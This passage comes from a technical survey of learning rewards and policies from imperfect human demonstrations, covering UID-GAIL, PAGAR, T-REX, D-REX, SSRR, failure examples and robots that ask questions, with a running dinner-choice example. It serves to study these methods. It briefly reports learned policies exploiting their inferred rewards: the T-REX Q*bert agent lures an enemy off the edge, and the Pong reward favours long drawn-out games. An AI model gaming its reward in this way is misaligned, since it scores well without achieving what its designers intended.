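Once the learner orders donuts 70% of the time, removing its share from the record leaves another 70/30 mixture, so its behaviour stops changing. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their method favours the good demonstrations early in training, but at equilibrium the learner imitates the whole mixture, including the mistakes. They regard this as a sensible progression from good examples to the rest, but someone who wants to recover intent has to stop training before the learner reaches that equilibrium.

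In the UID-GAIL experiments, simulated robots learned from one optimal controller and three worse ones, which were either half-trained or had random noise added. UID-GAIL scored 20% to 52% higher than ordinary adversarial imitation across six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Treating the learner's behaviour as unlabelled, as PURL does, gave results similar to, and sometimes worse than, those of ordinary adversarial imitation. UID-GAIL usually worked best with α = 0.7. Its gains remained at the end of training, so the learners had presumably not reached the equilibrium.

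One test used ten recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. Only three counted as optimal. UID-GAIL did better than the four methods it was compared with. The operators probably made the kind of mistakes a beginner would also make.

The methods in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) don't depend on this resemblance, but they need someone to rate some of the demonstrations. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one of these methods, given ratings computed from the true reward, came close to UID-GAIL on two of the three robots. In the dinner example, rating even one evening would require knowing which restaurant the person wanted.

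## Keeping several candidate goals and gathering more evidence

A learner that must choose one reward usually picks the one that best fits the demonstrations. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that fitting the data differs from fitting the task. A reward fits the data if the demonstrations score well under it compared with other behaviour. It fits the task if every policy that does the task acceptably scores higher than every policy that doesn't.

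*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives an example in which the reward that best fits the demonstrations produces a policy that fails the task. A traveller has to reach each of two places with a probability of at least one half, which requires choosing a particular first move between 50% and 70% of the time. The candidate rewards are mixtures of a reward for the first place and a reward for the second. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the demonstrations best by putting all the weight on the first place. A policy trained on that reward always makes the same first move and reaches the second place less than a quarter of the time.

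### Training against an adversary

Zhou and Li's method, PAGAR, keeps every reward under which the demonstrations do reasonably well. Leaving out a term that favours varied behaviour, a reward r stays in the candidate set if

best possible score under r − demonstrations' score under r ≤ tolerance.

The method then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, or shortfall from the best possible score, over this set. In practice, PAGAR trains two policies and a reward network in turn:

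1. The "antagonist" policy learns to score as high as it can under the current reward.
2. The "protagonist" policy, which the user will keep, trains on the same reward, using the antagonist's attempts as well as its own.
3. The reward network changes to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if the demonstrations start to score too badly.

In the traveller example, a wide enough tolerance brings in rewards that also value the second place, and the protagonist then succeeds.

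The guarantee follows from minimizing worst-case regret. Suppose the best policy scores 100 under the candidate reward that fits the task, and every policy that scores at least 70 is acceptable. Suppose also that some policy comes within 30 points of the best score under every candidate, including the wrong ones. PAGAR's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, so it must also come within 30 points under every candidate. It therefore scores at least 70 under the right reward, without the learner having to identify that reward.

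The formal theorem has more detailed conditions, but the two most important are that the candidate set contains a reward that fits the task and that some policy close to the demonstrations has low regret under every candidate. Zhou and Li expect these conditions to hold most easily for tasks with a clear success or failure, such as reaching a target.

They tested PAGAR on small mazes with ten demonstrations. It needed fewer attempts to learn than the adversarial methods it was built on, and its advantage grew when they cut the demonstrations to one. It also did better when the learner had to practise in mazes with more obstacles than the demonstrator had faced. They then tested it on four simulated robots, with no practice during training. Adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score by 4% to 15% on three robots and made no difference on the fourth. Each robot had only four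 runs, and the largest gain was smaller than the spread of the existing method's results.

### When the demonstrations do badly

These experiments used only good demonstrations. If demonstrations do badly under the true reward, a narrow tolerance excludes that reward, while a wide one includes too many other rewards.

The ten dinners show both problems. The record scores 0.7 per evening under the donut reward and 0.3 under the café reward, while the best possible score is 1 under both. With a tolerance of 0.4, only the donut reward qualifies, so the learner orders donuts every night. With a tolerance of 0.7, both rewards qualify, and the policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses a restaurant by tossing a coin, as we would expect from the half-maximal regret bound.

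PAGAR compares its policy with the best policy under each reward, whereas the weighted-vote method compares its policy with the demonstrator. The coin does better than the person did if they want the café, and worse if they want donuts.

Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow tolerance and adjusting it according to how well the learner does. Someone then has to judge whether the learner did the task, and that judgement is new evidence about the goal.

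### Learning from a ranking

Ranking the demonstrations from worst to best is one way to supply such evidence. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used rankings in their T-REX method. It trains a reward network to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher total rewards, applying the Boltzmann formula to each pair of demonstrations. A policy then learns to maximise that reward by trial and error.

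Suppose three demonstrations show a robot walking 10, 20 and 30 metres, ranked from worst to best. Cloning the best one gives a robot that walks 30 metres. A reward of 1 per metre explains the ranking, and a robot that maximises it will walk 60 metres if it can. Ordinary IRL fits a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, whereas the reward in T-REX only has to match the ranking, so all the demonstrations can be poor under it.

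To do better than the best demonstration, a learner must assume something about how the pattern continues. If a baker who wants five grams of salt ranks loaves with two, three and four grams, the ranking fits equally well with a reward that peaks at five grams and one that keeps rising with more salt.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs, ranked by true score. The table shows the average score from the best of three training runs. "Cloning" is a version of behavioral cloning that, like T-REX, learns without seeing the demonstrator's actions.

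| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. When novice humans provided the demonstrations for five games, it beat the best one in three. But a high score doesn't always mean that T-REX learned the intended goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly for play better than the demonstrations. The policy scored well because it learned a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

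Rankings can contain errors too. In one robot task, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs ranked wrongly. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they put 63% to 88% of pairs in the true order, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Those workers had a short description of each game's aim and no stake in the result. A ranking can correct a systematic error only if people judge the behaviour better than they perform it, and someone who ranks their own dinners while walking past the donut shop may make the same mistake in the ranking as in the choice.

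### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and old recordings often have no rankings. Later that year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which produces its own rankings. D-REX clones the demonstrator, then creates progressively worse versions of the clone by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks these versions from least to most noisy and trains a reward function on that ranking, as T-REX does.

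The paper also explains why rankings help. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out every weighting that puts the pair in the wrong order. A random comparison removes about half of the remaining weightings, so seven leave less than 1%. Comparisons made by adding noise are not random in this sense, and many may rule out the same weightings.

A second result gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator:

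best score − demonstrator's score > planning error + 2 × reward error / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, the reward error is the largest mistake in the inferred reward across all situations, and the planning error measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best policy's. With a reward error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet if the inferred reward stays equally accurate, but may also make the reward harder to infer.

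D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse. For the dinners, a clone that picks at random a fraction η of the time eats donuts on a share

0.7(1 − η) + 0.5η

of evenings. This falls from 70% with no noise to 50% with nothing but noise. D-REX ranks the versions with more donuts higher and infers that donuts are good. If the person wants the café, the ranking is upside down, because each added bit of noise sends the clone to the café more often.

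The assumptions can also hold overall even if the demonstrator has a bad habit. A driver who always parks too far from the kerb is still much better than a random policy. Noise makes the clone crash more often, but it also makes it park too far from the kerb less often. The habit is therefore most common in the highest-ranked versions, so the learned reward may favour it.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, also objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. With three runs, fitting the ranking puts the middle run's reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether the noise levels were 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. When Chen and colleagues added noise to trained policies in ten games and robot tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve whose form varied by task.

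Their method, SSRR, fits such a curve. It uses adversarial IRL to get a rough reward and a policy. It then scores noisy versions of the policy with that reward, smooths the scores into an S-shaped curve, and trains a new reward to reproduce the curve. On three simulated robots, the resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. A real robot that learned a table-tennis stroke this way returned the ball 32% faster than the person who taught it, with 40% more topspin.

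SSRR corrects the size of the steps in the ranking but still takes their direction from the demonstrations. It learns its rough reward by imitation, so if the person usually gives in to temptation, the curve starts high at the donut end.

Some newer methods don't depend on noise making behaviour steadily worse. Pan and colleagues point out that this may not happen in complex tasks, and their method instead compares real demonstrators of different skill by guessing who took each action. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to surpass the demonstrator by adding curiosity to adversarial imitation. A model trained on the demonstrations predicts what will happen next, and the learner earns extra reward where the prediction is wrong. It also earns a bonus for visiting situations it has rarely seen. The method outperformed the experts on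 Atari games and simulated robots, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that curiosity may lead a learner to pursue something the demonstrations don't imply. New situations and high scores go together in many games, but seeking novelty would be little help to a person who wants the same dinner every night.

### Examples of failure

A failed demonstration can also be useful if someone has labelled it as a failure. Brown and colleagues describe two early methods that use such demonstrations. Grollman and Billard (2011) had people sort failed attempts into those that overshot the target and those that fell short. If one throw lands a metre beyond the basket and another a metre in front of it, a robot can aim between them without seeing a successful throw. Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) trained a policy to match the features of successful demonstrations and avoid matching those of failed ones.

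Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robotics now has too few examples of failure. Imitation datasets usually leave failures out, so the reward models trained on them learn almost entirely from successes. Tian and colleagues tested three current reward models on videos of real robots that human evaluators had scored. When comparing two attempts at the same task, the models agreed with the evaluators about which was better 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would give 50%.

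The models' scores tended to be too high. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores because the lid was still moving towards the table. One of the models had trained on artificial failures made by altering recordings of successes, but Tian and colleagues argue that these don't resemble real robot failures.

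They then gave one model, which uses GPT-5 to judge videos, examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of the failures helped little, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also showed how the score should change from moment to moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller on tasks with no recorded failures.

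One objection is that robots' lack of touch and sound might explain the errors better than missing data does. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge the same videos well without touch or sound. Another objection is that a model could report when it is unsure. They answer that a model that has seen only successes has little basis for estimating how often it mistakes a failure for a success. This seems right, although people still have to decide what counts as a failure, and they would pass on to the model any mistake they don't recognise.

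### Asking about what the demonstrations leave open

The learner can also choose which evidence to request. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

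The method gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i × θ_i × amount of feature i),

where θ_i is how much the person cares about feature i and β_i is how reliably they attend to it. If β_i is near zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about θ_i. The robot looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations, and it compares this with the variation in simulations where the demonstrator did or didn't attend to the feature. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about, asks for new demonstrations, and gives them more weight for that feature.

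In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. They gave extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, or after an explanation of which feature the robot was uncertain about. The score measured how good the routes chosen using the learned reward were, on a scale from the worst available route to the best. It rose by 0.021 after the explanation, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot.

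These differences are small, and the explanation alone did not produce them. With the explanation but without the extra weight on the named feature, the score fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may help mainly by indicating to the robot what the person was attending to. It didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

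In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons, because people may find it easier to recognise something they struggled to demonstrate. The robot keeps its beliefs about the features that the person demonstrated well, discards its beliefs about the uncertain ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare two routes, chosen to make the answer as informative as possible, and says which feature to focus on.

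In simulations without these explanations, the revised beliefs scored 13% higher than a standard method after five questions. The explanations helped at first, but the score later declined when only one feature was uncertain. If every answer concerns the distance to a person, the robot never learns how to weigh that distance against spilling the coffee.

In a study with another 12 people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. On a scale of physical effort, answering questions scored 3.8, compared with 31.7 for moving the arm by hand in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

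In both studies, participants were told what to care about and the robot had the correct list of uncertain features, so the studies test whether questions help people convey a goal they have just been given. A robot that chooses its questions by looking for variation would also miss a consistent mistake. If a person always passes ten centimetres from the laptop because they wrongly think that is safe, the distance hardly varies, and the robot has no reason to ask about it.

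### One stated regret

The dinners do vary, so a learner would have reason to ask about them. Suppose that after one of the donut dinners the person says, "I wish I'd gone to the café." We can't tell from the record alone which restaurant they prefer, so we can start from even odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who wanted the café say this after 40% of their donut dinners, and people who wanted donuts say it after 5%. After the remark, the odds are 8 to 1 that the person prefers the café. A helper that orders from the café every night now has an expected regret of about 1.1 dinners in ten, compared with five for a helper that flips a coin.

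The result depends on the 5% figure. Some people who enjoy donuts say they regret them because they think they should. If they say this after 30% of donut dinners instead of 5%, the odds fall to 4 to 3.

Hearing the remark more often may not help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this person expresses regret after every donut dinner, whatever they want, and an 80% chance that the original rates apply. One remark then favours the café by about 2.2 to 1. If the person repeats the remark after each of five donut dinners, the odds fall to about 1.04 to 1. A person who meant it would rarely say it five times in a row, so habit becomes the more likely explanation.

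Sincere regret can also mislead, because it depends on when the learner asks. Suppose donuts are worth 6 at the table and −4 an hour later, while a café dinner is worth 1 and has no later effect. Donuts are better overall, with a total of 2 against 1. But an hour after eating them, the person feels only the −4 and may well wish they had gone to the café. Regret can lead people to overweight later discomfort, just as temptation leads them to overweight immediate pleasure.

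The wording of the question can also affect the answer. If the robot says it is unsure about health and asks the person to focus on that, it will probably hear more regret about donuts than if it asks which evening they would repeat. The robot should also ask about the café evenings, because some people wish they had gone to the other place wherever they eat. If this person regrets both kinds of dinner equally often, the remark about donuts is not evidence that they prefer the café.
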